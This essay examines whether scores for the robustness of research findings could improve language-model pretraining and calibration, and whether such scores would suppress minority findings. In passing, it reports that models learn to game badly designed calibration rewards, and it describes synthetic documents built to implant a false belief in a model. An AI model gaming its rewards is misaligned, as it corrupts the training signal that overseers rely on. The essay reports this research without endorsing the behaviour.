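A developer can include the score in the training text as a label, such as the line "Robustness: low" before a document. The model then learns what sort of text tends to follow each label. Someone who later wants answers that are less sensitive to their assumptions can put "Robustness: high" in the prompt.

Training with labels can make a model perform worse if nobody supplies a label later. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on an artificial language with five levels of grammatical rules. Each level had two versions, so there were 32 possible grammars. Half of the training texts came with labels that identified the versions at some or all of the levels. The models then had to complete new texts correctly without labels.

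| Labels used in training | Correct after 5 tokens | Correct after 10 tokens | Correct after 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Three levels | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five levels | 0% | 74% | 83% |

When the labels were missing, the models trained with them could not infer which grammar applied from only a few tokens, while the model trained without labels could. With a longer prompt, the models trained with labels could infer the grammar and sometimes did better than the unlabelled model. They also predicted text more accurately when Higuchi and colleagues supplied the labels.

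A short question such as "Does noise slow people down?" contains no clue about how robust the answer is. The result for five tokens is therefore a reason for caution, although robustness labels describe the evidence for a claim, not the grammar of a text. Including a label in every prompt would be an obvious precaution.

A more ambitious aim is for the label to affect what the model believes, even when nobody mentions the label later. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) showed that this can happen in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages.

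1. The model read statements linking aliases to people, along with questions and answers about the aliases. One random tag marked statements that were consistent with the answers, and another marked statements that were not.
2. The model read statements about new aliases, again with the two tags, but with no questions or answers.

Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when the statements about them had carried the reliable tag. The tags were random strings, so the model could only have learned what they meant in the first stage. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it was stronger in larger models and when the tags were more consistently right. For reasons that remain unexplained, the model did even better on direct questions about who an alias referred to when the statements had carried a completely new tag rather than the reliable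 one.

*Taken out of context* (2023) trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots from two sources, TechNews and BusinessNews. When TechNews was right more often, the models learned to answer according to its descriptions.

In both experiments, the models learned to trust a source because its statements helped them predict *other training text*. Suppose hundreds of other pages repeat a claim labeled "Robustness: low", while a claim labeled "Robustness: high" comes from an uncited thesis. The first claim would be more useful for predicting other pages, so the model might learn to trust claims labeled low more than claims labeled high. To prevent this, a developer could add questions whose answers come from strong evidence, such as large replications, so that the labels help predict the truth.

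A label that only warns the model may also have little effect. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 40,000 artificial documents that supported a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. The model often used the claim in other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and defended it in debates. The apparent credibility of the documents mattered little. Adding a statement that the documents were false reduced the model's belief only when the claim was wildly implausible. Fragile research claims are usually plausible, so a short warning might not be enough.

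Models respond somewhat better to labels in their prompts. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026), researchers swapped the "high" and "low" reliability labels on pieces of evidence without changing the text. In 49 of 50 comparisons, the models' confidence and their decisions to look for more evidence responded appropriately.

However, they may not respond by the right amount. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), models answered multiple-choice questions with four options after seeing a hint from a source with a stated accuracy $r$. If the source's mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the hint should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by

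$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

At an accuracy of 25% this equals 1, so the hint should make no difference. Yet on average, both models tested moved towards the suggested answer at 25% and even at lower accuracies. A label such as "45% of specifications support this claim" might likewise be less effective than a developer expects, because simply reading the claim makes the model more confident in it.

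Labels also go out of date when someone re-analyses a study. A developer could put a document identifier in the training text instead and keep the scores in a separate database. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) showed that models can learn to cite the source document for a piece of knowledge if the training text contains such identifiers and presents the knowledge in varied forms. A program could then look up the latest score for the cited document. This would help users judge an answer, but it wouldn't change what the model has learned.

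### Rewriting claims as reports

A web page containing the sentence "noise slows people's responses" presents that claim to the model as fact. A developer could rewrite the sentence as "this page claims that noise slows people's responses", which would be true even if noise had no such effect.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make this distinction central to Scientist AI, a proposed system that would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. They would convert all training text into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would appear as facts. Nearly everything else would appear as a claim by a named source, with the place and date. For example, the training data would record that the Flat Earth Society claimed that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards,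 rather than presenting the acceleration as a fact.

The system would then treat the truth of each claim as an unknown that might explain why people made it. Nine websites might assert that noise slows people down because it does, or because they all copied one article. If eight of them copied the ninth, those eight pages would be equally likely whether the claim was true or false, so they should barely change its probability. The system could also learn which sources tend to be right.

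A robustness score could be another piece of evidence in this design. "Five of eleven specifications supported the claim" is a computed result, so it could appear as a fact. A score that a program guessed from the text would appear only as that program's estimate, and the system would have to learn how far to trust it. The developer would not need to choose a weight for each claim, because the system would work out how much the evidence should change the claim's probability.

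This method seems the best of the four in principle, but it is the least developed. Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it. They intend to train the system from scratch rather than adapt an existing language model. They also assume that the system can learn to judge plain facts in subjects where nearly all its training data consists of claims, and say that experiments must test this.

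Rewriting the text for an ordinary language model would be easier, but might achieve much less. Such a model would still match frequencies, but they would be the frequencies of reports such as "a website claims that noise slows people". If a user asked whether noise really slows people, the model might repeat the most common claim. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, warnings had only a weak effect, which also suggests that a model can absorb a claim despite the words around it. To avoid this, the developer would probably have to train the model to answer direct questions using the evidence as well as the reports.

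### Has anyone tried the full proposal?

No published experiment seems to have trained a language model on scores for robustness or strength of evidence, whether by filtering, weighting, labelling or rewriting. The closest work is probably that of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, whose tags changed how much a model learned from new statements. But in their main experiment, the tags perfectly predicted which statements agreed with the answers. Under the working estimate, only 58% of the claims that a program labelled robust from their text would be true. The tags had less effect as they became less consistent, so labels like these might have little effect.

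A first experiment could use invented findings, so that the model couldn't already know which were true. The researchers would generate a dataset for each finding, run a multiverse analysis, and write articles that repeated some findings much more often than others. They could then train otherwise identical models with each of the four methods and compare the models' beliefs with the truth.

The experiment would need at least two comparison models. One would train on the robustness scores after the researchers shuffled them among the findings. If it did as well as a model with the real scores, the improvement would have come from changing the training procedure, not from information about robustness. The other would train on scores based only on how many articles repeated each finding, to check whether the robustness scores added any information beyond popularity.

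## What favouring robust claims would do to calibration

Suppose nine in ten documents about noise claim that it slows people down. A model that gives the claim a probability of 90% is *calibrated to the text*, because its probability matches how often documents make the claim. A model is *calibrated to the world* if its probabilities match how often claims are true, so that nine in ten of the claims it gives a probability of 90% are true. Pretraining rewards only calibration to the text. The two kinds of calibration roughly coincide for capital cities, where most documents are right, but probably not for research findings.

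Journals prefer positive results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes that models inherit this bias and overestimate how often experiments succeed. It suggests testing this by showing models the plans of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, without the results, and comparing their predictions with what happened. If the hypothesis is right, a model could match the medical literature perfectly and still predict that too many drugs will work.

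Robustness scores could bring the two kinds of calibration closer together, either by changing what the text contains or by giving the model information the text lacks.

### How pretraining calibrates a model

Pretraining adjusts the probabilities of tokens, so it isn't obvious that a model should be calibrated about meanings. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different token sequences but the same answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested for *semantic calibration* in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They asked a model each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. A semantically calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

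Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is that a miscalibrated model has missed an easy improvement. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. It could reduce its average training penalty by moving some probability away from its top answer on all those questions. With two possible answers per question, moving from 70% to 60% would cut the penalty from 0.696 to 0.673. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would help. They assume that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn, and support this with weaker proofs and with experiments.

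To make the adjustment, a model has to estimate before its first word how likely it is to end up with a Paris-type answer. That is often impossible in *chain-of-thought* reasoning, where the model works through a problem in writing before answering. The explanation also doesn't cover *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training that rewards good answers, because that stage no longer penalises the model for assigning the wrong probabilities to text.

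The results of more than 650 experiments fit this account. Nearly all models with only pretraining were well calibrated when they answered directly, regardless of size. Many models with later training were overconfident. In one family, a version trained on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but further training to favour preferred answers over rejected ones made its calibration much worse. Chain-of-thought reasoning made pretrained models underconfident in mathematics. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up too small a share of the 50 answers.

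The trivia and mathematics questions in these experiments mostly have settled answers, so they can't distinguish the two kinds of calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues note that their theory gives no reason to expect calibration on a test of common human misconceptions. A fragile finding that hundreds of websites repeat is more like one of those misconceptions than a settled fact such as the name of a capital city.

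### What a robustness score is worth

In the working estimate, 200 of the 300 true claims and 100 of the 300 false claims are robust. The table shows the Brier score a model would get on all 600 claims under four policies, first using measured robustness and then using a program's weaker estimate of robustness from text.

| What the model believes | Measured robustness | Score guessed from text |
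|---|---|---|
| Every claim at 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Each group at the rate at which it is true | 0.222 | 0.243 |
| Fragile claims deleted, the rest at the rate at which they are true | 0.236 | 0.247 |
| Fragile claims deleted, the rest certain | 0.292 | 0.333 |

The first row is the usual score for always answering 50%.

In the second row, with measured robustness, the model assigns a probability of 67% to robust claims and 33% to fragile ones. Out of every three robust claims, two are true, with a squared error of 0.33² = 0.11 each, and one is false, with a squared error of 0.67² = 0.44. The average is 0.222, and it is the same for fragile claims, of which one in three is true. This improves on the first row by only 0.028, but forecasts of research results rarely score much better. The p-value formula of Vu and Faridani scored 0.216 on replications.

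The third row represents a filter that deletes the fragile claims. The model still scores 0.222 on the robust claims, but it was not trained on the fragile ones, so it gives them 50%, for a score of 0.25 on each. The average is 0.236, so deletion loses half of the gain. This model is also less well calibrated than the one that always answers 50%, because only a third of the fragile claims it holds at 50% are true. It still has the better Brier score because it separates the two groups.

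In the last row, the model treats robustness as proof that a claim is true. A third of the robust claims are false, and each receives a penalty of 1, which brings the average for the robust group to 0.333 and the overall score to 0.292. This is worse than the model would have done with no robustness information, as is the case whenever its confidence in the robust claims exceeds 83%.

Filtering could easily push a model past 83%. If the filter removes fragile claims and the arguments about them, nearly all the remaining documents on a subject may agree, and a model that matches their frequencies will then be nearly certain. Weighting has a similar weakness. If one document makes a robust claim and another denies it, doubling the weight of the first gives the claim 67%. But if no document denies the claim, its weighted share is 100% whatever the weight. To hold an undisputed claim at 67%,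 a model needs the claim's score and examples of how often claims with that score turn out to be true. Labels can provide the score but not the examples.

### When the score is noisy

If half of all claims are true, half get a high score, and the correlation between score and truth is $r$, then high-scoring claims are true with probability $(1+r)/2$. The best possible Brier score is

$$\frac{1 - r^2}{4}.$$

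The gain is proportional to the square of the correlation between robustness and truth. The score guessed from text is half as correlated with truth as measured robustness is, so the gain falls to a quarter, from 0.028 to 0.007, and only 58% of the claims it labels robust are true.

A developer could lose even that small gain by mistake. Suppose the developer re-runs a sample of studies, finds that robust claims are true 67% of the time, and trains the model to assign a 67% probability to every claim *labelled* robust and 33% to every claim labelled fragile. Each probability is off by about 8 points, which adds 0.007 to the Brier score and brings it back to 0.250. The developer should instead calculate the probabilities from the same kind of score the model will be given.

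### When the score fails in one field

Now suppose that the score works as before in most fields, but in one field a shared flaw makes false claims as robust as true ones. The model still assigns 67% confidence to robust claims in that field, but only half of them are true. Its Brier score there is 0.278, worse than if it answered 50% every time. If the field supplies one claim in ten, the overall score is still 0.228, which looks like a success. Adjusting the model's confidence to match its average accuracy would leave it overconfident in the flawed field and make it underconfident in the others.

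A robustness score can also mislead even if it separates true claims from false ones equally well in every field, because some fields have fewer true claims. In a field where 20% of claims are true, only 33% of the robust ones are true. A model that still assigned 67% to robust claims and 33% to the others would have a Brier score of 0.222, which is worse than the 0.160 it would get by assigning 20% to every claim.

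Published results do differ this much between fields. Vu and Faridani estimate that a finding with p = 0.05 has a 43% to 50% chance of replicating if it comes from an economics study that infers causes from observational data, compared with 10% if it comes from experimental social science.

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, measured a similar failure in medicine. They trained a model to predict, before answering, whether its answer would be correct. Its answers were correct about 81% of the time on a set of emergency hospital cases and 50% of the time on exam questions. After training on the emergency cases, the model was too confident about the exam questions, though less so than before training. After training on the exam questions, it was too cautious about the emergency cases, and its Brier score there worsened from 0.124 to 0.167. In both directions,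 it became better at ranking the cases it could answer above those it couldn't. A robustness score might transfer between fields in the same way, with the order roughly right and the probabilities wrong.

### Whether models respond to the quality of evidence

Labels can improve calibration only if models adjust their confidence to the quality of the evidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, do this. Both stated higher confidence when the supporting evidence came from a reputable source rather than an anonymous post, or from a controlled experiment rather than an eyewitness, but their accuracy and calibration did not always improve.

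The models handled bad evidence less well. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 misleading information about mathematics problems, its stated confidence rose from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. GPT-4o's confidence fell slightly, from 92% to 88%, but it was right only 17% of the time. In measurements based on the models' token probabilities or repeated answers, explanations that reached the right answer by a guess or a vague memory had much the same effect as good evidence.

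Tayebi Arasteh (2026) reports a larger, less encouraging test in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*. In it, 22 open models graded the evidence behind medical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. The typical model was right 22% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A simple statistical program that read the models' internal activity was right 47% of the time, but it relied largely on the wording of the claims and did not carry over to other topics or grading systems. The task was also somewhat unfair, because many of the grades came from an automatic assessment of a trial's methods, which a one-sentence claim may reveal little about.

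Newer models still tend to overreact to evidence. Igoe and colleagues measured the ratio of the change in belief that the outcomes justified to the change a model actually made, both in log-odds, so a ratio of 1 is ideal. An untrained open model, Qwen3, had a ratio of 0.13 when it answered without reasoning, which means its changes were about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better but also overreacted. Training raised Qwen3's ratio to 0.89 in one version. Another version had the best Brier score of all the models but a ratio of only 0.41, so a good overall score doesn't guarantee that a model gives each piece of evidence the right weight.

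Models can also mistake more evidence for better evidence. Li and colleagues used questions that take three paragraphs to answer, each building on the one before. With only the first two paragraphs, an untrained model was 71% confident that it could answer correctly, but it was right only 6% of the time. The same mistake would be harmful in judging research claims, because nine articles about the same experiment provide no more evidence than one.

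### Training confidence directly

These habits may be correctable. Li and colleagues had their model answer each question ten times with different subsets of the evidence, then trained its confidence to match how often it was right. With two of the three paragraphs, its confidence fell from 71% to 16%. Across four models and three sets of questions, this training cut Brier scores by 20% to 60%.

Training on many different amounts of evidence was essential, because a model could be perfectly calibrated by giving each question its average success rate and ignoring the evidence. Li and colleagues showed that the squared error splits into one part from getting a question's average wrong and another from failing to follow changes in the evidence, and calibration does not reduce the second part. A robustness label is such a change in the evidence, so an ordinary calibration test could miss a model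 that ignored its labels.

Reinforcement learning can also train confidence, given a suitable reward. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn how people express confidence but not how often those people are right. Rewarding only correct answers doesn't help, because a model gets the same reward whatever confidence it states. Rewarding only a low Brier score has a different problem. A model with a 50% chance of being right would be penalised 0.25 on average for trying its best, but nothing for giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

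Combining the two rewards solves this. If the model states a confidence of $c$, it earns $1-(1-c)^2$ for a correct answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. A model that is right with probability $p$ does best by stating $c = p$, and its average reward is then

$$p\left[1-(1-p)^2\right] - (1-p)p^2 = p^2.$$

This rises with $p$, so the model gains both by being honest and by answering as well as it can. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes this method as reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models learn to game badly designed rewards on realistic questions, and that rewards like the combined one resist this.

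Confidence training doesn't always carry over to new subjects. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a model trained on general-knowledge questions with a Brier reward became better at ranking its answers to mathematics problems. But its average calibration error on those problems was 33%, about the same as before training. A training target based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, reduced the error to 3%.

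Models also seem to be trainable to predict research outcomes. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), fine-tuning improved models' Brier scores from about 0.25 to between 0.16 and 0.21. A developer could add robustness labels to the pretraining data, then use claims with known outcomes to teach the model how much to trust each label. The main obstacle would be the shortage of such claims.

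Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained calibration in a different sense. They asked 12 models for random numbers from a specified distribution, such as a bell curve with a given centre and width. Training typically made the errors two to four times smaller, even for kinds of distribution the models had not practised, though it sometimes made them worse at arithmetic. This shows fine-tuning can change a model's probabilities quite generally. But the models learn to match a requested distribution, and a model that can imitate a fair coin may still be badly wrong about noise.

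### An experiment that would settle the matter

Researchers could train four models that differ only in how they use robustness scores. One would not use the scores, and the other three would use them to filter, weight and label documents, respectively. All four would be the same size and train on the same amount of text, with extra documents replacing those the filter removed. A fifth model with shuffled scores would show whether any improvement came from the scores.

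The test claims would need to come from studies published before the training text was collected, with replication attempts made afterwards, so that no model could have read their results. Each model would give the probability that each claim replicates, and the researchers would ask the labelled model both with and without the label. They should test the models straight after pretraining and again after reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning might destroy any gain. They should also split the Brier score into resolution and calibration, because a filter could improve resolution but worsen calibration.

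The main difficulty is the number of claims needed. The table shows roughly how many the researchers would need for an 80% chance of detecting the expected gain over a model that always answers 50%. The estimates use the same assumed replication rates as before, 80% for true claims and 20% for false ones.

| Score and outcome | Correlation | Gain in Brier score | Claims needed |
|---|---|---|---|
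| Measured robustness, truth known | 0.33 | 0.028 | 250 |
| Measured robustness, replication | 0.20 | 0.010 | 750 |
| Score guessed from text, truth known | 0.17 | 0.007 | 1,100 |
| Score guessed from text, replication | 0.10 | 0.0025 | 3,100 |

The three rounds of the Predicting Replicability Challenge had 303 claims in total, too few for either row that relies on replication. A real model without scores would also predict better than chance, for instance by using p-values in the text, so the extra gain from robustness could be smaller and harder to detect.

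Small replications would add to the problem. For an experimental result in economics with p = 0.05, Vu and Faridani put the chance that the true effect is close to zero at 16%. A successful replication of the same size lowers this to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%. An experiment that uses replications to judge claims therefore needs them to be much larger than the original studies, or it will count many true claims as false.

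The researchers would then split the results by field, to find where the score fails, and by the number of sources that support each claim. If the score adds information beyond popularity, the biggest improvements should come where the score and popularity disagree, on fragile claims with many sources and robust claims with few. A model could also improve on average while losing true findings that few sources report, and the researchers would see this only in the split by number of sources.

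Each group in a split needs about as many claims as the table gives for the whole experiment. Splitting by ten fields would take 7,500 replications even with measured robustness, far more than anyone has run. Researchers could instead test the splits on thousands of invented findings whose truth they would know. They could then use real replications to check whether the overall result holds outside the laboratory.

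## What would happen to minority findings

A new finding often rests on one small study, whose result can easily lose statistical significance. Suppose researchers study a real effect with 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of a significant result. Their estimate will be 2.8 standard errors from zero on average, and significance requires 1.96. Suppose also that a defensible specification uses only half the participants, perhaps because it excludes everyone with an incomplete record. The expected distance from zero falls to $2.8/\sqrt{2}$, or 1.98 standard errors, and the chance of a significant result falls to about 51%.

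The chance is somewhat higher, 61%, if the full sample gave a significant result, because half of the sample shares the full sample's luck. The table compares this with two other cases.

| Source of the original significant result | Chance that it stays significant in half of the sample |
|---|---|
| A real effect in a study with 80% power | 61% |
| The same effect in a study four times as large | 98% |
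| Luck alone, with no real effect | 34% |

This specification is a good test of whether the effect is real when the study is large, but many true findings fail it when the study is small. Established claims usually have larger studies behind them, so a score that isn't adjusted for sample size would favour those claims.

Checking only whether the estimate keeps its sign would not solve the problem, because in half of the sample the sign would stay the same about 99% of the time whether or not the effect was real. The distinction between losing significance and reversing sign still matters, because losing significance is common. Across Gao and Xiao's finance grids, 43% of specifications kept the published sign but were not significant, and 32% reversed the sign.

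Findings that rely on a new method, as Patterson's date for the Earth did, will also look fragile in a grid full of older methods. AI agents may be especially likely to build such a grid. In Gao and Xiao's pilot study, most of the agents' disagreement disappeared after they read top-rated reports, largely because they imitated the reports.

### Counting the losses

Suppose a developer scores 1,000 minority claims, of which 100 are true, and deletes the low-scoring claims. Under the working estimate, the filter keeps two thirds of the true claims and one third of the false ones. The table also shows the results if the filter keeps only half of the true claims because samples are small, and if a program estimates the scores from text.

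| Filter | True claims kept | False claims kept | Share of kept claims that are true | True claims lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% | 0 |
| Working estimate | 67 | 300 | 18% | 33 |
| Only half of true claims pass | 50 | 300 | 14% | 50 |
| Score guessed from text | 58 | 378 | 13% | 42 |

Under the working estimate, the filter removes 18 false claims for every true one. That may be a good trade for a doctor who has to choose a treatment today. It could be a bad one for a researcher looking for new ideas, who could test doubtful claims if the filter left them in.

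### Why the score might help instead

Conclusions from small studies are not always sensitive to their assumptions. Experiment B had only ten volunteers, but a score based on re-analysis would still favour its claim, no matter how few sources repeated it.

A robustness score could change which of two claims a reader considers more likely. Suppose a reader gives a widely repeated claim a 60% chance of being true and an obscure one a 30% chance. Re-analysis then shows the popular claim is fragile, which halves its odds, and the obscure one is robust, which doubles its odds. The popular claim falls to 43% and the obscure one rises to 46%.

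Some evidence suggests that newcomers' findings are no more fragile than other people's. Gao and Xiao found that, among papers on the same natural experiment, the share of specifications that kept the published sign was 2.4 percentage points lower for every ten additional earlier papers (p = 0.013). The share supported was 1.6 points lower, which was not significant. Authors who had written fewer other papers on these events had more robust claims. Having an author at a leading business school made little difference after Gao and Xiao accounted for other features of the paper.

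An early paper about a stock market rule is not necessarily a minority finding, and all of these papers used data that the agents could obtain or approximate. Still, the results count against the assumption that a robustness score must favour insiders and crowded topics. The outcome probably depends on whether the scorers re-run the analyses. A program that estimates robustness from the text alone could easily misclassify findings as fragile because they come from a small sample or an unusual method.

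### Ulcers and bacteria

For decades, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid or stress. Two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, then examined stomach tissue from 100 patients and found spiral bacteria in 58 of them. In *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis* (1984), they suggested that the bacteria caused gastritis (inflammation of the stomach lining) and probably ulcers too. They were right, and the bacterium is now called *Helicobacter pylori*.

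Marshall and Warren's evidence on gastritis was robust. The bacteria were present in 38 of 40 samples with active inflammation and in only 2 of 31 samples with none. The link remained when they left out the 31 patients with ulcers. A second pathologist, who did not know the original gradings, re-examined 40 samples and agreed on whether gastritis was present in 36 of them.

The evidence on ulcers was thinner. All 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had the bacteria, as did 80% of those with gastric ulcers, according to *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*. If three of those 13 patients had been free of bacteria, the link with duodenal ulcers would no longer have been significant, so its fragility index is 3. Marshall and Warren acknowledged that a study of this kind could not prove cause and effect. Re-analysing their data could not have settled that question either. It was settled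 by trials in which doctors killed the bacteria and the ulcers healed.

Many specialists also considered the claim preposterous. *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) reports that an Australian medical society accepted 59 of the 67 submissions for its 1983 meeting but rejected Marshall's. A good robustness score would have rated the link between the bacteria and gastritis as supported and the cause of ulcers as untested, which would have been fairer than the response the claim got.

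The same score could have done harm thirty years earlier. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but he had used a stain unsuitable for spiral bacteria. Every re-analysis would have relied on the same stained samples, so his false conclusion would have looked robust. When Marshall and Warren later tried two stains on samples from 96 patients, a silver stain revealed the bacteria in 55 and the common Gram stain in only 33. A program that read the literature might have caught Palmer's error, because a paper he cited had warned about the stain.

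Researchers had largely abandoned the bacterial theory of ulcers before Palmer's study, although many accounts blame him for its loss. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the string "acid". Researchers had abandoned the theory partly because earlier scientists had blamed the wrong bacteria and others could not replicate their results. Giving those specific claims a low robustness score would have been right, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that no bacterium causes ulcers.

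### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had since drifted apart. Fano and Macchia note in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties* that half a century later, few scientists thought the idea worth attention. Today it is part of the standard theory of plate tectonics.

Several kinds of evidence supported continental drift. An article in Skeptic describes matching bedrock in Africa and South America, and ancient deserts and coal swamps whose locations make sense only if the continents have moved. Fossils of the same land animals also appear on both sides of the Atlantic, which they could not have swum across. A critic could explain the fossils by supposing that a land bridge once crossed the ocean, but that would not explain the bedrock. The conclusion therefore survives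 the loss of any one kind of evidence, which is Wimsatt's idea of robustness.

Wegener's explanation of *how* the continents moved was much weaker. Hamilton, in *A Geologist Way Ahead of His Time*, points out that Wegener wrongly described them as rafts floating about in denser rock. A single score for the whole theory would have combined a robust claim with a false one. If each claim had been scored separately, a model could have assigned a high probability to the continents having moved and a low one to Wegener's mechanism.

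Critics also had a fair complaint about how Wegener collected the evidence. INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift* quotes a 1922 review that accused him of "advocating a cause" and another critic who objected to a selective search of the literature. If one person picks all the evidence, the different kinds of evidence are less independent than they look. But NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* also describes personal attacks on Wegener, an outsider, and Pellegrini (2019) argues that evidence mattered less to scientists in this dispute than the usual story suggests. By 1937 Wegener's supporters had gathered much stronger evidence, but most geologists still rejected drift.

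Both stories are famous because the minority was right, so they are weak evidence of how often minorities are right. Few people remember the scientists who were also in the minority but blamed the wrong bacteria for ulcers.

### Keeping an idea alive long enough to test it

The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2010) used the ulcer story to introduce a model of how a group of scientists can give up a good idea too early. Each simulated scientist chooses between two methods, one of which succeeds slightly more often than the other. They try the method they think is better, then update their beliefs using their own results and those of their neighbours. If a scientist's initial belief about a method is described by two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then after $s$ successes in $n$ attempts, the estimated success rate is

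$$\frac{\alpha + s}{\alpha + \beta + n}.$$

For example, suppose a scientist starts with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 3$ for the first method, which gives an estimated rate of 25%, and $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1$ for the second, which gives 75%. If the true rates are 80% and 75% respectively, the second method will keep performing as expected, so the scientist will probably never try the first and never learn that it is better.

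When an unlucky run leads one scientist to drop the better method, neighbours who still use it can correct the mistake. But if everyone sees every result, the same run can lead the whole group to drop the method, and then nobody collects the data that would show the error. In Zollman's simulations, groups in which each scientist saw the results of only two neighbours found the better method more often than groups that shared everything. Stubborn initial beliefs also helped, but combining them with limited communication left groups divided for too long. Zollman concluded that disagreement is valuable if it is temporary.

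A widely used language model could have an effect similar to sharing every result. If it gave thousands of researchers the same low probability for a fragile claim, few of them might test the claim, and the probability would stay low for lack of new data.

However, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) found that the benefit Zollman reported from sharing less depends on the numbers chosen for the simulation. Radomski and colleagues add that real examples are hard to find. Scientists who disagree usually stay divided instead of all switching to the wrong theory, and someone is more likely to notice a mistake in a widely shared result.

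The broader idea, that groups benefit from keeping several options open for a while, has more support. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many ways of improving group decisions, including reluctance to switch and errors in communication, work for this reason. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* questions whether such diversity is the decisive factor. The safest lesson for a developer is to keep low-scoring claims available rather than restrict what researchers can read.

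### Finding a minority that knows better

Most people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a way to recover the correct answer, Harrisburg, from such a group. They ask people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

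People who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania expect to be outnumbered, while those who think it is Philadelphia expect nearly everyone to agree with them. As a result, fewer people choose Philadelphia than predicted. Prelec and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model of two questions, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

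| | Is Philadelphia the capital? | Is Columbia the capital? |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of how many will say yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical for both questions, so no method based on them alone could get both right. The predictions differ, so a method that also uses them can tell the questions apart.

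Across 490 real questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It did best on state capitals, with 48% fewer errors, compared with 14% fewer on general knowledge. It cannot help if the available evidence is misleading or nobody in the group knows the answer, so it would probably have failed in a survey of stomach specialists in 1980.

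Web pages don't come with predictions of what other people believe, although a phrase such as "contrary to what most doctors believe" is a rough substitute. A program could use such phrases to find minority claims whose supporters know the majority view and reject it anyway. That would not be enough, because people who believe the Earth is flat also know they are outnumbered. The method requires the claim to have more support than people expect.

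### What existing filters remove by accident

Filters that developers already use can have side effects unrelated to their purpose. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to samples of web pages and counted how many mentions of people each one removed. The table shows the results for three of them.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Men from post-colonial backgrounds | Women from post-colonial backgrounds |
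|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list removed a larger share of mentions of women, partly because many of its most frequent matches were sexual terms. The two quality filters removed more mentions of men. They were also bad at removing harmful text. The Reddit-based filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of the sentences other filters had flagged as harmful.

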